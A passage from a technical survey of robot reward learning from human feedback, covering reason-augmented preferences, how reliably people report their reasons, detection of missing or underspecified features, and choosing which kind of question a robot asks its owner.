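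Adding tags to the comparisons clearly improved the results, but regularisation, which needs no human input, improved them more. With regularisation in place, adding tags raised the success rate at one setting, lowered it at the other, and barely changed the annotators' judgements. The vehicles kept farther from obstacles with tags at both settings. Perhaps the tags worked partly as another form of regularisation, by giving the network a second task that kept it from fitting the 350 comparisons too closely.

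This design also doesn't make the reward depend on the stated reason. The network has to predict the tag "safe clearance", but it can still score the route on something else. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds this link into the training. Its method, ReCouPLe, converts each trajectory and each written reason into a list of numbers. It splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. If someone chose route B because of the laptop, the first part would be B's closeness of 0.1, and its height of 0.6 would belong to the remainder.

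Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so a reward model could wrongly learn to favour that colour. They then swapped the colours. On a picking task, a model trained on two tasks without reasons ranked 60% of pairs correctly. An adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method, which added the reason as a side task, reached 62%, and ReCouPLe reached 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still reached 78%. Its lead was smaller when the models trained on four tasks. A program wrote all the reasons, and each one correctly named the cube's size.

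### Can people separate the features?

All of these methods assume that a preference has parts a person can name. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preference about bounciness, colour or size. Features can also interact. If the laptop matters only when the cup is full, "Does the laptop matter?" has no single answer. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs features that a designer can explain to users, which rules out unnamed features like SIRL's.

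People may not choose by adding up weighted features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) modelled how people chose between homes or films with nine listed attributes. A weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. An owner who looks only at the laptop would name it as the reason every time. A robot that assumes a weighted sum could then misjudge how the owner would choose between two routes equally close to the laptop.

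### Does silence mean indifference?

The cup's owner, with weights (2, 1), might mention only the laptop when explaining the choice of B over A. Swapping the heights would then push w_H towards zero, even though the owner cares about height. Suppose a new route avoids the laptop completely but lifts the cup to a height of 1. A robot that ignored height would prefer this route to B, but the owner would consider it worse, with a cost of 1.0 against 0.8.

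Research on travel choices suggests that this risk is real. Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, analysed 3,792 route choices by 237 Australian drivers, who also said which of five attributes they had ignored. Saying that they had ignored an attribute, which is stronger evidence than silence, did not mean that drivers were indifferent to it. In a model that estimated the groups separately, drivers who said they had ignored tolls had a median sensitivity to tolls about a fifth that of the other drivers. For running costs, the figure was more than half.

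For one attribute, unpredictable travel times, drivers who responded more strongly were more likely to say they had ignored it. Hess and Hensher blame the way the survey presented this attribute, which suggests that poor wording can make people's statements misleading rather than just uninformative.

People also ignore features for different reasons. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* (Alemu et al., 2011) found that some respondents ignored a feature because it didn't matter to them, while others did so to make the choice easier. A zero weight is right for the first group but not for the second, who might care about the feature in an easier choice.

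What people mention also depends on the situations they have in mind. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) models a speaker who helps a listener pick mushrooms. Telling the listener which mushroom to take works best for one immediate choice, but describing the features works better if the listener will face many choices. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) uses a related model and adds that a speaker focused on the immediate choice may exaggerate. For example, an owner who shouts "Forget the height!" as the cup nears the laptop may be talking only about the next few seconds.

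A learner can allow for this by treating such statements as evidence that a weight is small, instead of proof that it is zero. Hess and Hensher assume that each attribute has a hidden importance, which affects both what people choose and what they say they ignored. Their model gave more believable estimates of what drivers would pay to save time than one that took the statements at face value. *Masked IRL* similarly penalises reliance on numbers marked irrelevant instead of deleting them.

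The strict version of ReCouPLe trains everything outside the stated reason to make no difference between the two trajectories. The looser version only requires the stated reason to make a larger difference than everything else. The strict version did better when size explained every choice. The looser version did better in a test with four or five possible reasons per task and misleading background colours, scoring 79% and 90% on two tasks against 71% and 76%.

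### Do stated reasons match choices?

For decades, psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They attributed their choices to differences between the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar with the comparisons used to train language models. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. Some of their explanations still fitted the original choice, but others defended the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an answer that linked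 Lucifer's name, the "morning star", to Venus, then praised the other answer for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer a planet. Explanations after undetected swaps were no different from genuine ones in length or timing, so a learner couldn't use either to filter them out.

The participants were judging unfamiliar text, often with no strong preference, and the page had misled them about what they chose. Wu's results therefore show that people can sincerely give a reason for a choice they never made, but they don't show how often the reasons people give are wrong in ordinary cases.

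Morris and colleagues measured that more directly, with much more encouraging results. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films and then rated how much each of the nine attributes had mattered to them. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Leaving out people who had relied on a single attribute lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

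Participants also described their own weights better than observers did, even though the observers saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. So participants were probably not just working out their reasons afterwards from their choices.

The stocking experiment and the housing studies are compatible. Nobody would list a stocking's position as a reason for liking it, whereas Morris and colleagues labelled every attribute and told participants to pay attention to how they chose. A feature question offers a list, as the housing studies did, but a robot's movements don't come with labelled values, and the true reason may be missing from the list. An owner who is worried about tilt but can choose only "laptop" or "height" may well pick one of them anyway.

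Accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires or ability tests that Morris and colleagues tried reliably predicted who would be accurate. A robot would therefore have to estimate each owner's accuracy. For example, it could check whether the owner's stated reasons predict their later choices, and lower β for feature questions if they don't.

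## Detecting missing and under-taught features

If a robot's list of features leaves out the cup's tilt, the robot can't learn that its owner minds spills. A feature can also be on the list but underspecified, meaning the robot can measure it but can't tell how much it matters to the owner. Closeness to the laptop is underspecified if the owner was concentrating on keeping the cup upright and demonstrated routes that passed the laptop at many different distances.

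The owner has to teach a missing feature from scratch, for example with feature traces, while an underspecified feature only needs more evidence about its weight. Either way, the robot first has to detect the problem. Standard reward learning helps little with this, because it looks for the best available weights even when none of them are good.

### Feedback credited to the wrong feature

Suppose the robot knows only about height, and initially considers it equally likely that the owner dislikes height (a weight of 1) or likes it (a weight of −1). The owner, whose true weights are (2, 1), prefers B to A, C to A and B to C because of the laptop, but the preferred route is also the higher one each time. With β = 1, these three answers raise the robot's odds that the owner likes height to 2.7 to one. If it asks the same questions again and gets the same answers, the odds rise to 7.4 to one.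 The robot would then choose route D if it were available, which is even higher than B and has a true cost to the owner of 1.5 instead of 0.8.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) produced this effect with 500 simulated people. Each person had random preferences about a robot arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table, and gave one demonstration before answering ten comparisons. The learner, an existing method called DemPref, assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Mehta and Losey measured its regret, which is how far the learned route falls short of the best possible route under the true reward.

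DemPref did better with all three features than Mehta and Losey's proposed method, which uses no features. When one feature was missing, DemPref's regret rose with more comparisons because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

### Was there an easier push?

A robot might catch such mistakes by looking at how much effort a person puts into a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people don't push a robot arm harder than they need to, so an owner who wants the cup higher will push it upwards. If the owner pushes hard to the side and the cup rises a little, they probably weren't trying to raise it.

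When the robot feels a push, it works out how the push would change its known features over the rest of the route. It then searches for the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The difference is the wasted effort:

wasted effort = (size of actual push)² − (size of smallest push)²

estimated β = k / (2 × wasted effort)

Here k is the number of independent directions a push can have, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Other methods usually fix the rationality parameter β in advance, but this one estimates it from each push. A low value means that if the known features were all that mattered, the person would have to be acting almost at random.

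The formula follows from the Boltzmann model. Among pushes that produce the same feature change, the probability of the actual push is approximately given by

log P(push) = −β × wasted effort + (k/2) × log β + constant

The first term decreases as β grows when the person wastes effort, while the second increases. Their sum is highest at the estimate above.

Suppose height is the robot's only feature, and simplify the push to two directions, so k = 2. The owner pushes the cup 4 units sideways and 1 unit up. A push of 1 unit straight up would have changed the height just as much, so the wasted effort is 17 − 1 = 16 and the estimated β is 0.06. If the owner had pushed the cup half a unit sideways and 1 unit up, the wasted effort would have been 0.25 and the estimated β would have been 4.

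The simplest way to use the estimate is to compare it with a threshold. In the online version of FERL, Bobu and colleagues have the robot pause and ask for feature traces if β is below 0.1, a value they did not tune extensively. With the units in this example, the robot would ask for a new feature after the first push but not after the second. The right threshold depends on how the robot measures effort, so 0.1 may not suit a robot that measures it differently.

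The 2018 method doesn't ask for anything. It learns less from pushes that it can't explain:

new weight = old weight − step size × P(explained) × (corrected total − planned total)

This is the same kind of update as in FERL, except that it is multiplied by P(explained), the probability that the known features account for the push. Suppose a push turns route A into route C, raising the height by 0.2. With a step size of 1, the robot lowers its weight on height by 0.2 if P(explained) is 1, but by only 0.02 if P(explained) is 0.1.

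Bobu and colleagues needed examples of pushes about both known and unknown features to turn β into a probability. Twelve people corrected a moving arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. The researchers then calculated β as if the robot knew about different subsets of these features. β was close to zero for pushes about unknown features and significantly higher on average for pushes about known ones. The values for known features varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others. An inefficient push about height may therefore look like a push about an unknown feature, even when the robot knows about height.

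In a further study, 12 participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The relevant feature was sometimes missing from the robot's model. When it was missing, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than treating every push as fully explained. When it was present, regret did not differ significantly, so the caution seemed to do little harm. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't think the robot understood or completed the task any better, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the person meant by it.

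### Known features can hide a missing one

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and updates the probability of every combination after each demonstration. It concludes that it can't explain the demonstrations if

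most probable β < ε for every set of weights

where ε is a threshold. All the sets of weights must have the same overall size, because larger weights could otherwise make up for a smaller β and the threshold would be meaningless.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficient movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, its confidence was low for all the weights.

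The method was less reliable when features were correlated. From a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident that the participants who took them cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced this confidence, because other participants' routes did not avoid the laptop.

The robot could also have too little confidence in a correct feature. Its height feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the ideal demonstration of staying low would bring the cup down to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. All 12 demonstrations together still pointed to the correct weights.

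Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They think a more basic limitation is that a flexible reward function can nearly always be made to explain what a person did. A robot with many features, or with a neural network instead of features, would need a lot of varied input before it could tell that none of its explanations worked.

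### Pushes with side effects

Even if the robot has every relevant feature, the owner's push can change some of them by accident. It is hard to move a seven-jointed arm away from a laptop without also raising the arm or tilting the cup. FERL updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, a rule Bobu and colleagues took from Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), who studied these unintended changes.

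Suppose the robot starts with weights of (1, 1), and the owner pushes the cup from route A to route B to get it away from the laptop. Closeness falls by 0.7 and height rises by 0.5. With a step size of 1, updating both weights gives (1.7, 0.5), as if the owner had wanted the extra height. Updating only the closeness weight gives (1.7, 1), a ratio of 1.7, which is much nearer to the owner's true ratio of 2 than the 3.4 from updating both.

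Under this rule, an owner who meant to change two features has to push twice. The rule also depends on scale, because a feature measured in small units will usually seem to change most. In their confidence estimates for corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead handle accidental changes by calculating a separate β for each feature. The robot can then give a lot of weight to the change in closeness and little to the change in height.

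### Learning without a list of features

Mehta and Losey avoid the problem of an incomplete list by training a neural network to score the robot's raw state without a list of features. They treat each kind of human input as a set of comparisons. For a demonstration, the robot generates many slightly bent versions of the route and uses the Bradley-Terry model to train the network to score the person's version above all of them. The network also learns to score a correction above both the piece of the route it replaced and bent versions of the correction. When a person picks one of two routes, the robot uses only that comparison, because the chosen route may still be far from ideal. The robot trains three networks on all these comparisons and plans a route that maximises their combined score.

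Because the robot generates the bent routes itself, a few demonstrations can provide a lot of training data. But the method assumes that people demonstrate roughly what they want. If an owner can't reach the far side of the table, every demonstration will stop short, and the robot will learn that stopping short is better than going slightly farther.

With one of the three features missing, this method had lower regret than DemPref after the ten comparisons. Mehta and Losey also tested it against FERL and Coactive, which assumes the robot already has every feature. Ten simulated people taught three tasks (staying close to a table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright) with one demonstration and 19 corrections each. When the robot lacked the main feature of the task, their method had lower regret than Coactive in two tasks and lower regret than FERL in all three, even though FERL also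 received ten traces on top of the 20 inputs. When the robot had all the features, their method did no better than the other two, and in the cup task it did worse than both.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that FERL learned more accurate rewards than a network trained on demonstrations, but the two comparisons used different networks. The earlier network learned from at most ten demonstrations in the tasks with a missing feature, whereas Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections and from the bent routes. Each team was also testing its own method against someone else's. The results suggest that features are most valuable when the list is complete, and that a well-trained network may be safer when it isn't. But the network's flexibility makes it harder to tell when the robot has learned the wrong reward. Fifteen people taught a real arm with Mehta and Losey's method, but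 that study compared it only with other methods that don't use features.

### Features the owner forgot to show

When the owner's demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances, a standard learner infers that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) to find underspecified features and ask about them.

The usual Boltzmann model has one β for the whole demonstration. ASQ has a separate one for each feature:

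P(route) is proportional to exp(β₁ × w₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × w₂ × feature 2 + …)

Each β measures how carefully the person attended to that feature. Because β and the feature's weight w appear only as a product, the robot can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop (w near zero) from one who wasn't paying attention to it (β near zero), even with more demonstrations of the same kind.

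Demonstrations can show which features to ask about. If a person is controlling a feature, its values should be similar in every demonstration. Suppose the owner demonstrates four routes with heights of 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30, and values for closeness to the laptop of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The variance is about 0.0003 for height and 0.067 for closeness, which suggests that the owner was controlling the height but not the closeness to the laptop.

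Variances are hard to compare directly because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues simulated people attending to each possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature varied across ten demonstrations when the simulated person was attending to it and when the person was not. The robot uses these records to judge how probable an observed variance is in each case.

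It then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected:

P(neglected set given variances) is proportional to P(set) × product over all features of P(variance of feature given attended or neglected)

Suppose that the observed closeness variance has a likelihood of 0.1 if the owner was attending to the laptop and 0.8 if not, and that the height variance has a likelihood of 0.9 if the owner was attending to height and 0.2 if not. If all the sets are equally likely beforehand, the robot gets these probabilities:

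| Neglected features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 9% |
| Closeness | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 73% |
| Height | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 2% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 16% |

The robot picks the most probable set, which here contains only closeness. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so four features give 16 sets and eight give 256. This is one reason ASQ first uses a language model to shorten the list of features. The other is that features nobody cares about also vary a lot, and asking about them would waste the owner's time.

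The language model keeps a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and drops it if this is unclear. In one of the simulations, a bowl was among the objects it was supposed to drop, so ASQ would never ask about the bowl, even if it were an heirloom.

For the features that remain, the robot tells its owner something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", then asks for more demonstrations that focus on the laptop.

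### Weighting the new demonstrations

If the robot pooled the old and new demonstrations, the careless distances in the old ones would still count as evidence that the owner doesn't care about distance. The new ones could also mislead it, because an owner concentrating on the laptop may let the height vary.

ASQ therefore learns one set of feature weights but uses different values of β for the two groups of demonstrations. β is low for closeness and high for height in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones, so the robot learns about each feature mainly from the demonstrations in which the owner was probably attending to it. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated people.

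In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The four relevant features were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height and the cup's tilt. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that addressed the robot's question. ASQ generally learned a better reward than a robot that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as one that was told which features the person had neglected. When two features were neglected, the size of its advantage depended on which two. ASQ also worked with four irrelevant objects in the scene, after the language model had filtered the list.

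Neglecting a feature didn't always do much harm. When the simulated person ignored height, the robot's routes scored well from the start, because routes that were good on the other three features were often low too.

These simulations probably make detection look easier than it is. The simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, and the robot's records of normal variance came from people simulated the same way. Real owners may attend to the laptop for half a route and then forget about it. ASQ also assumes that variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person attended to, but real features are often correlated.

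### Does asking in words help?

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told the participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The participants taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without saying why. In another, it first showed the route it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave three demonstrations about the person and three about the laptop in every condition.

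The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward and measured how much the routes chosen using it improved. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test routes, the average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 when it gave no guidance and −0.016 when it showed a route. The first result differed statistically significantly from the other two, though all three changes were small.

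However, the robot used ASQ's weighting only when it named the feature. Without the weighting, the demonstrations from that condition gave a change of −0.017, about the same as the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, naming the feature still gave the best average result, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations.

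Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. This has some support, because participants who were shown a route often misidentified the neglected feature, while those who heard its name usually said they had emphasised it. But if the weighting works nearly as well without the explanation, a robot may sometimes be able to skip the question. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't settle this.

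The wording also caused confusion. Some participants thought a robot uncertain about distance to the laptop wanted to see a safe working distance, so they moved the mug closer than in the other conditions. Others kept it as far away as possible. As a result, participants varied more on the named feature than they did without the explanation, while the average distance hardly changed. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people what the feature means alongside its name.

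Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload or the time each demonstration took. Five participants liked it best, five preferred seeing the robot's route, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked seeing the route found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to respond to an abstract description.

The robot always named the correct feature in this study, so the study tested the question and the weighting, but not whether ASQ can find the features that real people neglect.

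### Telling the two gaps apart

A missing feature can look like an underspecified one. Suppose the owner steers the cup around a vase that isn't on the robot's list. If the vase is in a different place each time, the distance from the laptop will vary too, and ASQ may ask about the laptop. A feature can also seem to be missing when the robot already has it. If a tired owner pushes the arm carelessly, β will be low, and FERL may ask for traces of a new feature that the robot doesn't need.

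Merker and colleagues suggest an extension that might help, in which the robot first asks whether an uncertain feature matters. If the owner says the laptop matters, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. If the owner says it doesn't, and the remaining features still can't explain the routes, the robot has a better reason to suspect that a feature is missing and to ask for feature traces.

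## Choosing which kind of question to ask

A robot that doesn't know how much its owner cares about the laptop compared with height could request a demonstration, show two routes and ask which is better, or ask which feature matters more. These requests take different amounts of the owner's time, and people answer some of them more reliably than others. To choose well, the robot has to estimate how much it would learn from each kind of request.

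### The value of an answer

The usual estimate is expected information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

entropy = − sum over possibilities of P × log₂ P

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A question that someone answers one way 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Jeon and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model gives a probability for every possible answer to every kind of request, so the robot can calculate the gain for each kind in the same way:

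information gain = average of log₂ (P(answer given the weights) / P(answer))

Here P(answer) is the robot's overall prediction, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. The robot requests the kind of feedback with the highest gain, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. The rule is greedy because it maximizes only the next request's gain. Metz and colleagues have expressed ratings and descriptions as choices of the same form, so a robot could in principle include them in this comparison.

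Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

The person's uncertainty is how unpredictable their answer would be to someone who already knew the weights. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy but whose answer the robot can't predict.

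Suppose the robot considers weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally likely, and β is 1. If it asks "A or B?", an owner with the first weights picks B with probability 0.71, and an owner with the second picks B with probability 0.43. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits. But the owner's choice is noisy, so an average of 0.93 bits would remain even if the robot knew the weights. The answer therefore gives the robot only about 0.06 bits of information about the weights.

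If the robot asks "Which matters more, the laptop or height?" and the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the owner's is 0.47, so the question yields 0.53 bits, almost nine times as much as the comparison. The two questions would be equally informative if the owner answered the feature question correctly just under 65% of the time.

This advantage depends heavily on β and on what the robot already knows. If the owner were more consistent, with a β of 5, the comparison would yield 0.59 bits, more than the feature question. If the remaining candidates were (2, 1) and (4, 1), both owners would name the laptop, so the feature question would yield no information, while "A or B?" would still yield 0.05 bits with β at 1. A robot might therefore do best to ask first which feature matters more, then use comparisons to find out how much more.

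### Why some questions are useless

Many earlier systems chose questions by volume removal, the rule that Basu and colleagues used for their driving comparisons. In effect, it favours questions whose possible answers the robot considers equally likely. That seems sensible, but a question can have unpredictable answers simply because the person has no reason to prefer either one. With the same two candidate owners and β at 1, the two rules give these scores:

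| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Route A or an identical copy of A? | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Route B or route C? | 0.50 | 0.02 bits |
| Route A or route B? | 0.49 | 0.06 bits |
| Which feature matters more? | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |

Under volume removal, showing the owner the same route twice scores as well as asking which feature matters more. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing identical routes always gets the highest possible score under this rule. It gets the lowest score under information gain, because the owner is exactly as uncertain about the answer as the robot is. Comparing B with C also scores poorly under information gain, because the routes differ in cost by only 0.3 for either owner, which makes the owner's choice hard too.

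Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rules on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

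### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that could choose between asking for demonstrations and asking for comparisons. They used eight gridworlds, four for asking questions and four for testing, and a reward with three features based on the colour of each cell. In each of ten rounds, the robot made whichever request it expected to leave the smaller set of feasible rewards. This rule is simpler than information gain, and it treats every answer as error-free.

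On average across 50 true rewards, demonstrations narrowed the feasible set quickly and then stopped helping much, while comparisons narrowed it more slowly but further. A robot that could request both ended up with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations and learned faster than one limited to comparisons. The rule for choosing between them was slightly biased against comparisons, because it scored each comparison by its least helpful answer but each demonstration by its average result.

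Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot will receive some demonstrations and also ask some comparison questions, collecting the demonstrations first gives it at least as much information as collecting them last. Demonstrations the robot has no control over are equally informative whenever they arrive, but comparisons can be more useful afterward because the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

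The argument is convincing for a single comparison but weaker for a long series, because each greedy choice is the best only for the next step. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no guarantee over a whole sequence. The result also takes the number of demonstrations and comparisons as given, so it doesn't imply that a robot with five minutes of its owner's time should use any of it for a demonstration.

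In simulations, though, a single demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, started with one demonstration and then asked for ten comparisons. Without the demonstration, the robot needed 30 comparisons to reach the same accuracy in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, starting from three was worse than starting from one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to produce good demonstrations for an arm. The robot had become more confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

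Fifteen people also trained a physical arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the arm did the task better after the second kind of training, and most would rather use that method again. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. But they did not rate the mixed method as significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. The robot chose the comparisons by volume removal, and one participant found it hard to tell what they were meant to be about.

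### Choosing the room as well as the question

A robot can't learn some preferences in a given environment, however many questions it asks there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* therefore proposes choosing the environment first. Its algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), lists every constraint that feedback in the available environments could place on the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the list. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

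Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 layouts of a plain gridworld and 50 of a grid containing lava, holding out 10 of each from teaching. They compared it with the same number of queries drawn at random across the teaching layouts, and ran each comparison ten times. In the plain gridworld, rewards taught by HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts with every kind of feedback, while randomly chosen feedback led to substantially higher regret. In the lava grid, HSCOT's held-out regret was close to zero. Random selection covered only a small fraction of the possible constraints, even with demonstrations.

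HSCOT also needed few environments. In the lava grid, it used an average of 5.5 layouts for demonstrations and 12 for stops, compared with 7.1 and 15 for random selection. Stops needed the most layouts because each one gives information only about the route it interrupts.

The choice of queries changed which kind of feedback looked better. With random queries in the lava grid, the robot learned more from stops than from comparisons. When HSCOT picked the queries, regret was zero with comparisons across one full set of 50 layouts, while it averaged 0.188 with stops. Random comparisons therefore did badly largely because of which questions were asked.

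However, HSCOT assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, never makes mistakes and can work out in advance what each piece of feedback would reveal. A household robot can't choose questions this way, because it doesn't know how its owner will answer. The results are better read as an estimate of how much good selection could achieve. A robot could still apply the main idea by asking its next question in a room where the routes differ in some new way.

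### What a question costs the person

Information gain treats a 25-second demonstration and a 3-second answer as equally expensive. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot could take cost into account, and Bıyık and colleagues do so by subtraction:

value of a question = information gain − cost

The cost could reflect the time a question takes, how hard it is to understand, or how many similar questions the person has already answered. The robot should provably stop asking when even the best available question has a negative value. If every question in the cup example had a cost of 0.1 bits, the robot should ask which feature matters more, but not "A or B?". Setting the cost in bits is difficult because the theory doesn't determine how many seconds of the owner's time a bit is worth.

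Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, measured some of these times. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. The robot asked three kinds of question. It performed a movement and asked whether it was right, requested a demonstration from a particular starting position, or asked about a feature, such as whether it should keep the bottle at a certain angle. These are the average times in seconds:

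| Request | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this right?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Feature question | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

Demonstrations took nearly twice as long overall as either of the other kinds of question, and the person spent all of the extra time. Feature questions took more than twice as long to answer as "Is this right?", mainly because a few participants didn't understand them and needed the experimenter to repeat them. Without those cases, the average answer to a feature question took 4.1 seconds.

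Cakmak and Thomaz did not test comparisons. On a physical robot, a comparison would probably take longer to ask than "Is this right?", because the robot has to perform two movements instead of one. On a screen, a comparison can take much less time. The contractors who compared short clips for Christiano and colleagues usually answered within five seconds.

Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature questions were the smartest, and 11 thought the requests for demonstrations were the least smart. Ten found "Is this right?" the easiest to answer, five chose feature questions, and three chose demonstrations, but these differences in ease were not statistically significant. One person said a feature question "actually made me think". Another couldn't answer yes or no when the robot asked whether it could pour from different heights, because it depended. The robot always used the same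 kind of question for the same task, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

Cakmak and Thomaz also watched 12 people learn unfamiliar tasks from videos and ask an experimenter about them. The participants asked about features in 82% of their questions, asked whether an action was right in 14% and requested a demonstration in only 4%. This suggests that feature questions come naturally to people, at least as learners. But the participants often pointed at an object or acted out a movement as they asked, and a robot may have to do the same if its features are hard to put into words. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend relying mainly on feature questions, though they consider these the hardest to generate automatically in a form people can understand.

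Later studies give no simple ranking of question types by effort. Peng and colleagues found that judging every feature was harder and slower than making plain comparisons, but Merker and colleagues (2026) found that naming an uncertain feature made no significant difference to workload.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) accounts for both information gain and the burden on the person in one algorithm. Earlier work had mostly looked for the best question of a given kind, such as the best comparison. INQUIRE calculates information gain across several kinds of interaction and chooses both the kind and the question. A designer can adjust the burden assigned to each kind to suit the setting, for example by raising it for demonstrations when the owner finds the arm hard to move.

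A question can also have a drawback that is harder to measure. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that people use a robot's questions to infer what it has learned, and that questions chosen only to speed up its learning are often confusing or misleading. An owner who keeps seeing routes that pass over the laptop might conclude that the robot has ignored every earlier answer, even if it is only checking a detail.

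### Different answers, different reliability

Kinds of feedback differ in how reliable they are, as well as in how long they take. Someone who can easily recognise a good route may be unable to steer a robot arm along it, so their β should be lower for demonstrations than for comparisons. But most systems use one fixed β for all kinds of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the robot estimates β separately for each kind.

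They gave a person a known reward to follow and found the β that made the person's answers most probable. In simulated gridworlds, 20 of these calibration answers were enough to be useful. When people were very noisy, a robot with a fitted β learned much better rewards than one that assumed a β of 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. Fitting β also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or judged a route by its most intense moment, although the Boltzmann model doesn't describe either bias exactly. It didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

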